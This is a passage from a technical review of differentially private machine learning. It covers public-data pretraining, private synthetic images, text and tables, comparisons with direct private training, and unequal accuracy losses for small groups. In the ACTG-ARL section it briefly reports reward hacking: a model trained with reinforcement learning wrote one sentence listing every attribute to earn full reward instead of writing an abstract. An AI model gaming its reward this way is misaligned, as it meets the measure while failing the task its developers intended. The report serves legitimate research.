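These figures probably understate what pretraining can do. Mokhtari and colleagues shrank the ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32 pixels before pretraining. They reached 78.5% on CheXpert at ε = 1, which is 8 points below the result from Berrada and colleagues, who used more public images and a different network. Stronger pretraining might also reduce the 14-point loss on retinal images, but neither group tested this.

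Public data may also suit some populations better than others. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) notes that over 45% of ImageNet's images come from the United States and only 3% from China and India together. It warns that private models built on ImageNet may do badly on tasks from those two countries.

### Choosing the public data privately

If the match between public and private data matters this much, developers need a way to find the public data that matches best. Comparing candidate datasets on the private data leaks information, as tuning does. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, propose DP-MixMin, which learns the proportions in which to mix several public datasets.

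1. Train a small "proxy" model on each public dataset. The proxies never see private data.
2. Set aside part of the private data, usually 10%, and record each proxy's predictions on it.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted average of these predictions most accurate, using a variant of DP-SGD.
4. Pretrain a new model on the public datasets, mixed in proportion to the weights.
5. Fine-tune that model with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

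Steps 3 and 5 use different people's records, so each can use the full ε. Learning the mixture therefore uses some of the data but none of the privacy budget for fine-tuning. Step 3 is also easy to solve privately because it is convex and has only one parameter per public dataset. With k public datasets, the ε needed for a given error grows no faster than √k. Trying random mixtures and privately keeping the best can require ε to grow in proportion to k, because the number of mixtures to try grows exponentially with k.

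The image tests used the 14 diseases in ChestX-ray14 as separate private tasks. The public sources were the 14 label sets in CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. The first text test used Enron emails, with a privacy guarantee that covered everything a user had sent. The second used web pages about mathematics, with a guarantee for each page. Both text tests used 16 parts of the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, as public sources. All results below are at ε = 1. Higher AUCs and lower perplexities are better.

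| Private data | Score | Equal mix | DP-MixMin | Mix chosen without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, CheXpert as public data | AUC | 0.674 | 0.711 | 0.712 |
| X-rays, MIMIC-CXR as public data | AUC | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.723 |
| Enron emails | Perplexity | 19.9 | 16.8 | – |
| Mathematics pages | Perplexity | 14.1 | 12.2 | – |

Choosing the mixture privately lost almost nothing, even though the comparison in the last column had the advantage of using all the private data both to choose the mixture and to fine-tune. The comparison's fine-tuning was still private. On the emails, better public data helped more than a looser privacy budget. An equal mix had a perplexity of 18.2 at ε = 5, still worse than DP-MixMin at ε = 1. On the mathematics pages, the equal mix scored about 14.0 at every budget tested, so noise was not the limit.

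The paper also reports a 22.8% gain for detecting enlarged hearts, but that appears to be DP-MixMin's gain over no pretraining, not over an equal mix. None of the tests includes a model fine-tuned without noise, so they don't show how much loss remains. The email test was small, with 148 users and three runs per method. In the X-ray tests, the researchers also used private validation images to decide how long to pretrain, and the stated ε doesn't cover that use.

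The private step is necessary because the weights alone can reveal information about people in the data. When the researchers removed the noise from step 3, an attack on the weights showed a privacy loss of at least ε = 5.6.

### Stand-in data for tables

Suitable public data are scarcer for tables, since a table of flight delays is little help in training a model of hospital bills. Hod and colleagues asked language models to invent the data, which they call surrogate public data. They gave the models only a schema, which lists each column's name, meaning and allowed values. In one version, the model wrote rows directly. In the other, it worked out which columns influence which, gave a formula for each relationship and turned the result into a program that generates rows.

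They pretrained a classifier on these rows and fine-tuned it with DP-SGD on three real tables. For comparison, they also pretrained it on real public data, such as an earlier edition of the same survey.

The invented rows worked well on small tables. On a Spanish disability survey with 1,469 people, pretraining on real public data raised the AUC at ε = 1 by 0.19, and pretraining on rows written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 raised it by 0.17. On a workplace survey with 1,400 people, programs written by Claude gave gains of 0.07 to 0.21, depending on the privacy budget, and often beat the real public data. Pretraining on random rows gave almost no gain, and neither did rows with the right values in each column but no relationships between columns.

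Neither invented nor real public data helped on a US census table of 23,006 people, but both helped when Hod and colleagues kept only 5% of the table, about 1,150 people. Evidently, a model can learn as much from a large private table as it would from pretraining. Table size may also explain why Swanberg and colleagues found no benefit from pretraining synthesizers on invented data for Adult, which has 48,842 rows. The gains from pretraining shrink as ε rises, as they do on CIFAR-10.

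The size of the gains is uncertain. Hod and colleagues averaged over all the fine-tuning settings they tried, including bad ones, and bad settings probably affect a pretrained model less. The language models' training data may also have included earlier editions of the surveys, which were online before training ended.

Invented data was less useful for other tasks. No method of inventing rows was consistently best for tuning synthesizers such as AIM, and a table with arbitrary relationships sometimes worked as well as a realistic one. Real public data nearly always gave the best or second-best predictions of how much accuracy a synthesizer would lose at each ε.

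### Is public data really public?

Tramèr and colleagues' main objection is that DP fine-tuning doesn't protect anyone in the pretraining data, and web data contain things that people never meant to share widely. GPT-2's training data, for example, included a chat log whose participants probably didn't know they had been recorded. GPT-2 can also reproduce the phone number and address of a man they call Peter W., who once put them in a technical report to the government. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertised the result as private, its guarantee would be technically correct, but the model could still complete "The phone number of Peter W. is".

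Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm by spreading public information far beyond its original context, just as someone can do harm by collecting scattered details about a person and posting them together, even if each detail was already online. This is their answer to the objection that the harm happened when somebody published the information. They also fear that leaks from such models would make people distrust DP where it does protect everyone in the data, as in a census.

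Much of this dispute is about what "public" means. Hod and colleagues call a dataset public if using it consumes none of the privacy budget for a given private dataset. By that definition, rows invented by a language model are public, whatever personal data the model was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues ask instead whether the people in the data would expect it to be used this way. The two standards can conflict even for a single dataset. CheXpert is the private data in experiments by Berrada and colleagues and by Mokhtari and colleagues, but the DP-MixMin experiments use it as public data and give its patients no protection.

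Developers can avoid the problem by pretraining on safer data, but they lose some of the accuracy gain. Computer-generated patterns contain no personal data, but pretraining on them gave only about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, more than 20 points below pretraining on ImageNet. Openly licensed text such as the Common Pile is another option, though a licence only resolves copyright, and the text may still contain someone's phone number. Using DP during pretraining as well, as Google did for VaultGemma, protects the pretraining data too but greatly reduces the model's quality.

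### Who runs the model?

The remaining objection is that large private models can expose the data of the people who use them. The most accurate private models have been large, and a phone can't run the largest ones, so users have to send their data to a company's servers. Tramèr and colleagues compare two ways to reach the same accuracy. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model with DP protects the people in the training data but exposes users' data to the server, while a small model fine-tuned without DP can run on each user's phone but may leak its training data. They suggest training small models to imitate large private ones, and note that developers have since produced much better small models.

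Smaller image models are only slightly less accurate. On ImageNet at ε = 8, Berrada and colleagues got 88.5% accuracy with a model of 947 million parameters and 87% with one of 255 million, which takes up about a gigabyte. Their chest X-ray model has 72 million parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

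## How good are private synthetic text and images?

Under a strict privacy budget, private synthetic images can train a good classifier for a simple task but not for a hard one. At ε = 1, the best methods lose about 3 points of accuracy on a yes/no question about tissue samples, 19 points on CIFAR-10 and almost 60 on CIFAR-100. Synthetic text does even worse when the private collection is small. In tests on four medical collections, it kept less than half of what a classifier could learn from the real text. Accuracy depends heavily on how well the generator could imitate the private data before being trained on them.

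### Fine-tuning a generator with DP-SGD

The more common method trains a generator on the private records with DP-SGD. For text, it works as follows.

1. Start from a language model pretrained on public text.
2. Put a label in front of each private document, such as its topic or diagnosis, so that the model learns to write a document that fits a given label.
3. Fine-tune the model on these labelled documents with DP-SGD.
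4. Prompt the model with labels and sample as many documents as needed.

For images, the generator is usually a diffusion model. Its training mixes each image x₀ with random noise e:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · e

As t increases, a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the image goes from almost clean to almost entirely noise. A network takes x_t and t and learns to predict the noise e by minimizing the squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. Privacy comes only from the separate noise that DP-SGD adds to the gradients.

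The gradient for one image varies a lot with the t and e drawn for it. DPDM, the first private diffusion model, therefore averages the gradient over many draws for each image before clipping. Each image still contributes only one clipped gradient per step, so ε stays the same, but that gradient varies much less.

A GAN needs DP-SGD only for its discriminator, the network that tells real images from generated ones, because only the discriminator uses the private images. The generator learns from the discriminator's feedback, which counts as post-processing. In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models leak more information to membership inference attacks than GANs do at the same ε, although diffusion models typically produce better images.

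### Private Evolution

Private Evolution doesn't train the generator, so it also works with commercial models available only through an API. Lin and colleagues introduced it for images, and Xie and colleagues adapted it to text as Aug-PE.

Tab-PE applies the same method to tables. It counts how often each synthetic record is nearest to a private one, adds noise to the counts, and varies the synthetic records with the highest noisy counts for the next round. For text and images, the generator produces both the first random samples and the variations, and embeddings determine which sample is nearest to each private record. To make a variation, a language model can paraphrase a text, and a diffusion model can add some noise to an image and then remove it.

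Only the votes depend on private data. Each record adds one vote per round, so the sensitivity is 1 however large the generator is. The noise can still be substantial, though. With 29,000 private abstracts, 2,000 samples and ten rounds, a sample gets about 14 votes per round on average, and at ε = 1 the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 12. Samples that resemble many records stand out, but rare kinds of record are easily lost. Private Evolution also doesn't change what the generator can produce. If the generator never produces anything like the private records, the votes only select the least bad of its samples.

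### Simple and complex images

In *DPImageBench*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on seven image datasets. They shrank larger pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, trained classifiers on 60,000 synthetic images per dataset and tested the classifiers on real images. The table shows the accuracy of the best method in each case.

| Private images | Classes | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Real images |
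|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 81.7% | 87.3% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 74.5% | 78.4% | about 93% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 100 | 15.4% | 33.2% | about 75% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 10 | 70.7% | 83.6% | 97.5% |
| CelebA (faces, by gender) | 2 | 90.8% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Camelyon (tissue, by cancer) | 2 | 85.2% | 87.0% | 87.7% |

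The loss is smallest where there are many images per class and the classes are easy to describe. Camelyon has about 135,000 training images per class, whereas a generator for CIFAR-100 has to learn each of 100 kinds of object from 450 noisy examples. Loosening the privacy budget from 1 to 10 doubles accuracy on CIFAR-100 but still leaves it more than 40 points below the accuracy achieved with real images.

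No single method is best in every case. The seven best results at ε = 1 come from five different methods, so a data owner who had to choose one in advance would probably get somewhat worse results than the table shows.

Gong and colleagues also corrected a common error. Many earlier papers trained a classifier on synthetic images, kept the version that did best on the real test images and reported that score. This inflates the result and uses private data in a way the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Gong and colleagues instead picked the version with the highest count of correct answers on a separate set of real images, after adding Laplace noise to each count. Since these images aren't used to train the generator, this step can use the full ε without raising the total. The correction lowered accuracy at ε = 1 by an average of 1.3 points. The stated ε still leaves out the privacy loss from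 tuning the generators, although the researchers mostly kept the default settings.

### What pretraining adds

Two of the methods, DPDM and PDP-Diffusion, use the same diffusion network with 3.8 million parameters. DPDM starts from random weights, while PDP-Diffusion starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The table compares their accuracy and, at ε = 10, their Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better.

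| Private images | ε = 1, no pretraining | ε = 1, ImageNet | ε = 10, no pretraining | ε = 10, ImageNet | FID, no pretraining | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 89.2% | 94.5% | 97.7% | 97.4% | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 76.4% | 79.2% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28.9% | 59.3% | 36.8% | 70.1% | 110.1 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 17.3% | 130.2 | 19.9 |
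| EuroSAT | 48.8% | 46.6% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 168.8 | 24.2 |
| CelebA | 74.5% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 28.8 | 8.1 |
| Camelyon | 80.6% | 85.2% | 79.5% | 84.8% | 29.2 | 6.1 |

Pretraining doubles the accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in ImageNet. On the digit and clothing datasets, it helps at ε = 1 but not at ε = 10, where the private images are enough on their own.

The fidelity of synthetic images can be a poor guide to their usefulness. On EuroSAT, pretraining cut the FID from 169 to 24 but hardly changed the accuracy. The pretrained model apparently learned to produce realistic satellite images without learning much more about which kind of land each one should show. On MNIST at ε = 10, images from the DP-LoRA method had a poor FID of 95, but classifiers trained on them reached 97.1% accuracy. Much of that FID was due to image size, since it fell to 12 when Gong and colleagues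 enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 32 × 32.

A better match between public and private images helps more than a larger public dataset. PrivImage estimates which ImageNet categories most resemble the private images, adds noise to that estimate and pretrains on only the best-matching 5%. It is otherwise the same as PDP-Diffusion, but it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 from 59.3% to 74.5%. In a separate test at ε = 10, accuracy was 78.9% after pretraining on the matching 5%, 70.1% after pretraining on all of ImageNet and 53.8% after pretraining on a random 5%. Selection made almost no difference on EuroSAT, which has few close matches in ImageNet. DP-LoRA did best there, with 70.7% at ε = 1. It generates images in the compressed form produced by a pretrained network and trains only small matrices added to the model, so DP-SGD adds noise to far fewer parameters.

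Private Evolution depends even more on how closely the public training data match the private data. Its generator in the main comparison was a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, Private Evolution had the best FID of all the methods, 9.2, and an accuracy of 75.3%, close to PrivImage's 78.4%. On MNIST its accuracy was 32.7%, because a model of everyday photographs rarely produces anything like a handwritten digit. On EuroSAT its accuracy was only 36.8%. The CIFAR-10 comparison also favours Private Evolution in model size, since its generator had 270 million parameters and the private diffusion models had 3.8 million.

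Enlarging the private models improves them only slightly, though. Increasing PrivImage from 3.8 million to 44 million parameters raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 by about one point. With batches of 4,096, a 20-million-parameter model was slightly worse than the smallest one. Batches of 16,384 removed that dip, as the formula σ√d/B suggests.

Without public data, the best method on most of these datasets is DP-FETA, which first trains the model on noisy averages of private images. Protecting an average takes little noise, and the model learns rough shapes and colours from these averages before DP-SGD begins. DP-FETA reached 95.6% on MNIST at ε = 1 but only 35.1% on CIFAR-10.

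Simpler methods may be better at very strict budgets. On FashionMNIST at ε = 0.2, the best results came from DP-Kernel (71.2%) and DP-MERF (70.6%). DP-MERF adds noise once, to a summary of the whole dataset, and DP-Kernel adds it to the training loss, instead of adding it to gradients. But both scored lower at ε = 1 in the main comparison, DP-MERF by 8 points, even though a looser budget requires less noise. Privacy noise can't explain that drop, so differences of several points between methods may not be reliable.

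Most of these results are for small images. When Gong and colleagues raised the resolution of CelebA from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128 at ε = 10, average accuracy across methods fell from 84.0% to 65.6%, and average FID rose from 88 to 218. PrivImage's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 61.2%, about what a classifier would get by always guessing the more common label. Larger images need a more detailed generator and more training steps, and both increase the total noise DP-SGD must add for the same ε. The test kept the generators at their small default size, so better-suited ones would probably lose less accuracy.

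### Text from small, specialised collections

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *SYNBENCH*, tested text generators on nine datasets from medicine, finance and law, at ε = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. They compared four methods:

- DP-Gen fine-tunes a language model with DP-SGD.
- DP-Dfs does the same with a diffusion model for text.
- Aug-PE is the text version of Private Evolution.
- EPSVec, from 2026, finds the direction in a model's internal activations that separates the private texts from what the model would otherwise write. It adds noise to that direction once, then pushes the model along it during generation.

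EPSVec can produce any number of texts from a single noisy measurement. Some older methods add noise each time the model generates a token, so they use up their privacy budget after a limited amount of text.

The table shows micro-F1 scores, as percentages, for one classifier per medical dataset. Micro-F1 pools all the label decisions before computing F1. The private columns give the best score among the four methods, all of which except DP-Dfs use a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

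| Private text | Documents | Most common answer | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | Synthetic, no privacy | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoC (cancer research) | 10,301 | 9.1 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 30.6 | 53.0 | 74.0 |
| N2C2'08 (obesity in hospital records) | 620 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 75.5 | 87.4 |
| PsyTAR (posts on drug side effects) | 5,102 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 61.3 | 71.3 | 82.1 |
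| MIMIC (hospital discharge summaries) | 4,971 | 52.5 | 64.6 | 62.3 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

At ε = 1, training on the synthetic text gives between 27% and 41% of the improvement that real text would give over always guessing the most common answer. Privacy causes a little over half of the shortfall. The rest arises because even a generator fine-tuned without privacy noise doesn't reproduce everything that matters for the task.

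Results outside medicine vary just as much. On tweets about finance, the best private score at ε = 1 was 69 for one classifier, against 84 for real text. On European Union laws, it was 54 against 89. On refugee cases, no private method did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer, at any privacy budget. The best private result in the whole benchmark, for EPSVec on financial news, recovered 76% of the possible improvement.

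The synthetic texts look very unlike the originals. DP-Gen's articles on one financial news dataset had a MAUVE score of 0.90 out of 1 without privacy, but 0.01 with any of the four privacy budgets. Aug-PE's posts about drug side effects scored about 0.02 even without noise, but they made the best private training data for that task. Synthetic posts can evidently train a classifier to recognise a side effect without resembling the originals.

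Stricter privacy didn't consistently lower the scores. In the table, the best result for MIMIC is almost the same at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 4. For EPSVec on N2C2'08, one classifier's score fell from 59.0 at ε = 0.5 to 10.7 at ε = 4. Sun and colleagues suggest that the methods may fail to use a larger privacy budget, or that strong privacy may not have to reduce usefulness. They think the first is more likely, given how complex the data are.

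The other results support them. Every method scored well below real text at every privacy budget, so a larger ε had room to help. Chance probably plays a part too, because the error margins come from retraining the classifier three times on a fixed synthetic dataset and leave out the variation from rerunning the private generator. Privacy can't be the problem for EPSVec on N2C2'08, because it scored only 40.3 there even without noise.

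The datasets are also small for DP. The largest has about 10,000 documents, while Ponomareva and colleagues put the practical minimum for private fine-tuning in the tens of thousands. Larger language models didn't reliably help. With DP-Gen, moving from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters improved results on PsyTAR but worsened them on the refugee cases at every private budget. Generating extra text and discarding the worst, as judged without the private data, recovered some of the loss.

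Some scores may be too high, because the language models' pretraining data may have included parts of the "private" datasets. Sun and colleagues found higher MAUVE scores on datasets that overlapped more with a public web collection. In a controlled test with OLMo-2, whose training data are public, classifiers scored up to 3.4% higher when more of the private documents had appeared in pretraining.

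### Generating a table before the text

Larger collections and better planning of the privacy budget give much better synthetic text. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) used 28,846 biology abstracts and 240,294 clinical notes. Its method, ACTG, turns part of the problem into tabular data, which private methods handle well.

1. Define about eight attributes that describe the documents. For the abstracts, they include the research area, the organism and the type of data.
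2. Have a language model fill in the attributes for every private document.
3. Train AIM, the table synthesizer, on the resulting table with part of the budget.
4. With the rest of the budget, use DP-SGD to fine-tune a language model that writes a document from its attributes.
5. Draw synthetic rows from AIM and have the language model write a document for each.

ACTG beat Aug-PE, plain private fine-tuning and an earlier topic-based method called CTCL on every measure, at ε = 1 and ε = 4. At ε = 1, ACTG with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model produced abstracts with a MAUVE score of 0.775. A classifier trained on these synthetic abstracts to sort abstracts into eight fields had an F1 score of 0.73 on real abstracts.

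The table helps because noise does little damage to a few counts. When Hu and colleagues replaced AIM with a language model that wrote out the attributes, the attributes matched the real ones much less closely. Under DP-SGD, that model has to use part of its privacy budget to learn punctuation and other formatting, which contain no useful information about the private documents.

CTCL shows how the same idea can fail. It sorts documents into 1,827 topics, adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the number of documents in each, and sets negative counts to zero. The biology collection has only about 16 abstracts per topic. Many topics have none, and each of these gains about four imaginary abstracts on average. The topics also come from Wikipedia and can fit the documents badly. In one case, CTCL matched a child's dental record to a topic about fossils and dinosaurs.

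Private fine-tuning also makes the text follow the requested attributes less closely. The abstracts matched 66% of the attributes without privacy and 53% with DP. Hu and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each attribute it got right. The requests came from AIM's synthetic rows, so this used no more of the privacy budget. The model learned to write a single sentence that mentioned every attribute, which earned the full reward but did not resemble an abstract. To prevent this, they also trained it on the best of nine candidate abstracts for each request. The final version, ACTG-ARL, follows requests almost as well as the non-private model, and its MAUVE score stays high.

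These MAUVE scores aren't comparable with those of Sun and colleagues. Hu and colleagues show that weaker embedding models give the same synthetic text higher scores, and that many earlier papers used models that read only the first 256 tokens or fewer. Hu and colleagues used stronger, specialised models that read 512. Their results cover only biomedical text, and the stated ε doesn't account for tuning the split of the privacy budget between the table and the text. The model that fills in the attributes also reads every private document. In the main experiments this was Google's Gemini, so the data owner would have to trust Google's servers. An open model that can run on the owner's computers gave almost the same MAUVE scores.

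Aug-PE did badly on both collections. On the clinical notes, its MAUVE was below 0.05 even without noise. On the abstracts, it worked better with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than with Gemini, because Qwen's first attempts happened to be more like real abstracts. As with the digits and satellite images, ten rounds of voting weren't enough to correct first attempts that differed too much from the real data.

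### Synthetic data or direct private training?

A data owner who wants only a classifier can skip the synthetic data and train the classifier with DP-SGD. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared the options on the task of assigning diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from intensive care. Each of their 44,778 summaries had some of the 50 most common ICD-9 diagnosis codes, and every final classifier was a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

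- **Direct training:** train the classifier on the real notes with DP-SGD.
- **Synthetic notes:** fine-tune a 3-billion-parameter generator with DP-SGD, have it write 44,778 notes for given codes, and train the classifier on them without noise.
- **Distillation:** train two 3-billion-parameter "teachers" with DP-SGD, each with half the budget. One writes notes, and the other scores every code for each note. The classifier learns to reproduce those scores.

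The table gives the micro-F1 and, in brackets, its share of the 0.521 that the same model reached without privacy.

| ε | Direct training | Distillation | Synthetic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.258 (50%) | 0.217 (42%) | 0.220 (42%) |
| 4 | 0.279 (54%) | 0.289 (55%) | 0.228 (44%) |
| 6 | 0.304 (58%) | 0.330 (63%) | 0.222 (43%) |

Direct training is best at the strictest privacy budget, and distillation is best at looser ones. Synthetic notes do much worse than direct training at every budget and hardly improve as the budget loosens.

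The shares make all three results look better than they are, because a useless classifier would still score above zero. By a rough calculation from the paper's error rates, each code applies to between 7% and 15% of the notes on average. Assigning every code to every patient would then give an F1 between 0.14 and 0.27, so 0.22 may be no better than that. The classifier did learn something from the synthetic notes, though. The area under its precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose from 0.198 at ε = 2 to 0.225 at ε = 6, compared with 0.07 to 0.15 for guessing and 0.565 for the non-private model.

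The distillation results suggest that the synthetic notes trained a poor classifier because many did not match their labels, a narrower cause than the poor note quality that Dufour and Duncan blame. At ε = 6, the teacher that generated the notes for distillation had a budget of only 3, so its notes were probably worse than those in the synthetic-notes method. Yet the classifier trained on them scored 0.330 instead of 0.222. Its labels came from a teacher trained on real notes, while the labels in the other method were the codes in the generator's prompts. A private generator that often fails to follow its instructions, as the one in ACTG did, would produce many notes that don't match those codes. The teacher's scores also carry more information than a list of codes, which may account for some of the gain.

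The comparison may be unfair to direct training, which used a smaller model. The 3-billion-parameter teacher that assigned codes scored 0.321 at ε = 6 with half the privacy budget, better than the directly trained 1-billion-parameter classifier with the full budget. A large classifier trained with the full budget might therefore beat distillation, although a hospital would need more computing power to run it. Distillation also took 38 to 49 hours of training, compared with 5 to 10 for direct training.

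Image results from separate papers show an even larger advantage for direct training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, De and colleagues reached 94.7% accuracy by fine-tuning a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, 20 points more than classifiers trained on the best synthetic images. Part of this gap exists because De and colleagues started from a pretrained classifier, while the benchmark trained its classifiers from scratch on the synthetic images. Without public data, direct training reaches about 60% at ε = 1, compared with 35% for synthetic images.

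In principle, training a classifier directly on the private data is easier than training a generator. A classifier only has to learn which label goes with a given document, while a generator also has to learn how the documents themselves vary, from the same data and with the same privacy budget. A classifier trained on synthetic data learns about the private data only through the generator, and drawing more samples can't add information that the generator didn't learn.

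A large pretrained generator can remove this disadvantage if it has already learned what each label means. A language model can write a convincing complaint or a favourable review without any private data. It then has to learn from the private records only which topics and styles are common, which uses little of the privacy budget. The classifier can train on as many synthetic examples as it needs, with no clipping or noise. Training directly on the private records adds noise at every step, which could reduce accuracy more than the generator's small errors do.

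On Camelyon, synthetic images come close to this ideal. Classifiers trained on them at ε = 10 reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the same kinds of classifier trained on real images without privacy, so direct private training could do little better. The diagnosis codes are the opposite case, because the codes a hospital assigns depend on its own records and billing practice, and the generator had to learn these patterns despite the noise added for privacy.

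Synthetic data cannot be used for some tasks. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, study a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts a problem several times and a program checks its answers against the correct one. The problems may be confidential, such as exam questions. A generator could write new ones, but nobody would have verified their answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore clip and add noise to the combined gradient of all the attempts at each problem. At ε = 8, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 85% of the non-private improvement on one set of mathematics problems and 90% on another, but only 45% on common-sense questions. On the first mathematics set, the noise required for ε = 1 lowered accuracy by at most another 1.2 points, but the entire gain at ε = 8 was only 2.7 points.

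## Which groups and classes lose most?

Small groups and hard-to-learn classes usually lose the most accuracy. In one early experiment, private training lowered accuracy by 20 points on a rare handwritten digit and by 1 point on a common one. Such gaps aren't inevitable, since later private X-ray classifiers showed no larger differences between patient groups than non-private ones did.

### A group of 50 and a group of 5,000

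Suppose a table covers 50 people from one district and 5,000 from another, and a fifth of the people in each are unemployed. An agency publishes ten marginals with Laplace noise at a total ε of 1, so the noise on every count has a standard deviation of 14.

| | Group of 50 | Group of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 10 | 1,000 |
| Noise relative to that count | 140% | 1.4% |
| Chance that the published count is negative | 18% | Practically none |
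| Sampling error in the unemployment rate | 5.7 points | 0.6 points |

Statistics about smaller groups are less reliable even without differential privacy, but the noise added for privacy widens the difference. If one group has a hundredth as many people as another, its relative sampling error is ten times as large, while its relative privacy noise is a hundred times as large.

Better methods can't remove small groups' disadvantage, because the lower bound on the error in estimating a single share also applies within a group. At ε = 0.1, there are groups of 50 for which any private estimate of the unemployment rate is off by 10 percentage points or more at least 27% of the time. For groups of 5,000, the corresponding error is 0.1 percentage points.

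### Rare classes in DP-SGD

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were the first to demonstrate unequal accuracy losses in deep learning, in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). They cut the number of 8s in MNIST's training images from 5,851 to 500, kept about 6,000 images of each of the other digits, and trained a small network at ε = 6.2.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
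|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | – |
| Noise only | 93% | – |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

A batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s, so the network learned them slowly and their gradients stayed large. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient had a length of about 110 for the 8s and 11 for the common digits. Clipping shortened both to 1, so an 8 that needed a large correction had no more influence than a 2 that needed a small one. In a typical batch, the clipped gradients of the 8s could add at most about 2.3 to the sum, compared with 28 for a common digit. The noise in each direction had a standard deviation of 0.8. Adding noise without clipping did less harm, probably because the gradients of the 8s were then large enough to outweigh the noise.

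Groups with few training examples also lost more accuracy in other tasks. A gender classifier trained with differential privacy on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. A tweet classifier trained with differential privacy lost more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 training examples.

A group's size only partly determines how much accuracy it loses. In a set of nature photographs, the private model classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* derives a limit on each group's loss that depends on the group's share of the data, the strength of its distinguishing features, and how much clipping shrinks its gradients. A large group with complex data can therefore lose more than a small group with simple data.

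Some of these early losses were larger than necessary. The network trained on nature photographs had 27 million parameters and used batches of 32, so by the formula σ√d/B, the length of the noise vector was about 97 times the clipping norm. On MNIST, larger batches narrowed the accuracy gap between digits, but they also raised ε because the other settings stayed the same.

### Synthetic data that changes group sizes

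A private synthesizer can also make a group larger or smaller in the synthetic data than in the real data. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021), in *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, tested three generators on census, hospital and shopping records, and two of them on MNIST. PrivBayes made small groups larger (the "Robin Hood" effect), and PATE-GAN mostly made them smaller (the "Matthew" effect). DP-WGAN, a GAN trained with DP-SGD, roughly preserved class proportions when there were two classes and ε was above 0.1, but did so less well when there were many classes.

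PrivBayes enlarges small groups because it sets negative noisy counts to zero. Suppose it divides each district in the earlier example into 100 cells by age and occupation. The small district then averages half a person per cell. Setting negative counts to zero removes much of the downward error but keeps all the upward error, so the average count rises to about 5.3 and the district appears to have about 530 people. The large district averages 50 people per cell and stays at about 5,000. The small district grows from 1% of the table to almost 10%, but most of its synthetic residents come from noise.

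PATE-GAN divides the real records among several teacher networks, which vote on whether generated records look real. A student network learns from the noisy votes and guides the generator. Each teacher sees few examples of a rare group, so the teachers may reject good imitations of it, and the generator then learns to produce other records. When Ganev and colleagues cut the number of 8s in MNIST to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced no 8s, even without privacy noise.

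Classifiers trained on the synthetic data usually lost more accuracy on the smaller group, whether the generator had enlarged or shrunk that group. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN also created a false link between sex and income in its synthetic census data, although the researchers had balanced the original data so that the two were unrelated.

For comparison, they trained logistic regression with differential privacy on the real census data and varied the proportion of women. Without differential privacy, the model was more accurate for women than for men. The table shows the privacy budgets at which differential privacy lowered accuracy more for women than for men.

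| Share of women in the data | Women lose more at |
|---|---|
| 50% | ε ≤ 0.1 |
| 10% or 25% | ε ≤ 1 |
| 5% | ε ≤ 10 |
| 1% | ε ≤ 100 |

### Rare classes in financial tables

In finance, the rare class, such as customers who default, is often the more important one. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built private versions of CTGAN and TVAE and tested them on six tables. They scored classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing scores 0.50. The private results below are at ε = 1.

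| Table | Rare class, real | Rare class, DP-CTGAN | Rare class, DP-TVAE | Accuracy, real data | Accuracy, DP-CTGAN without noise | Accuracy, DP-CTGAN | Accuracy, DP-TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
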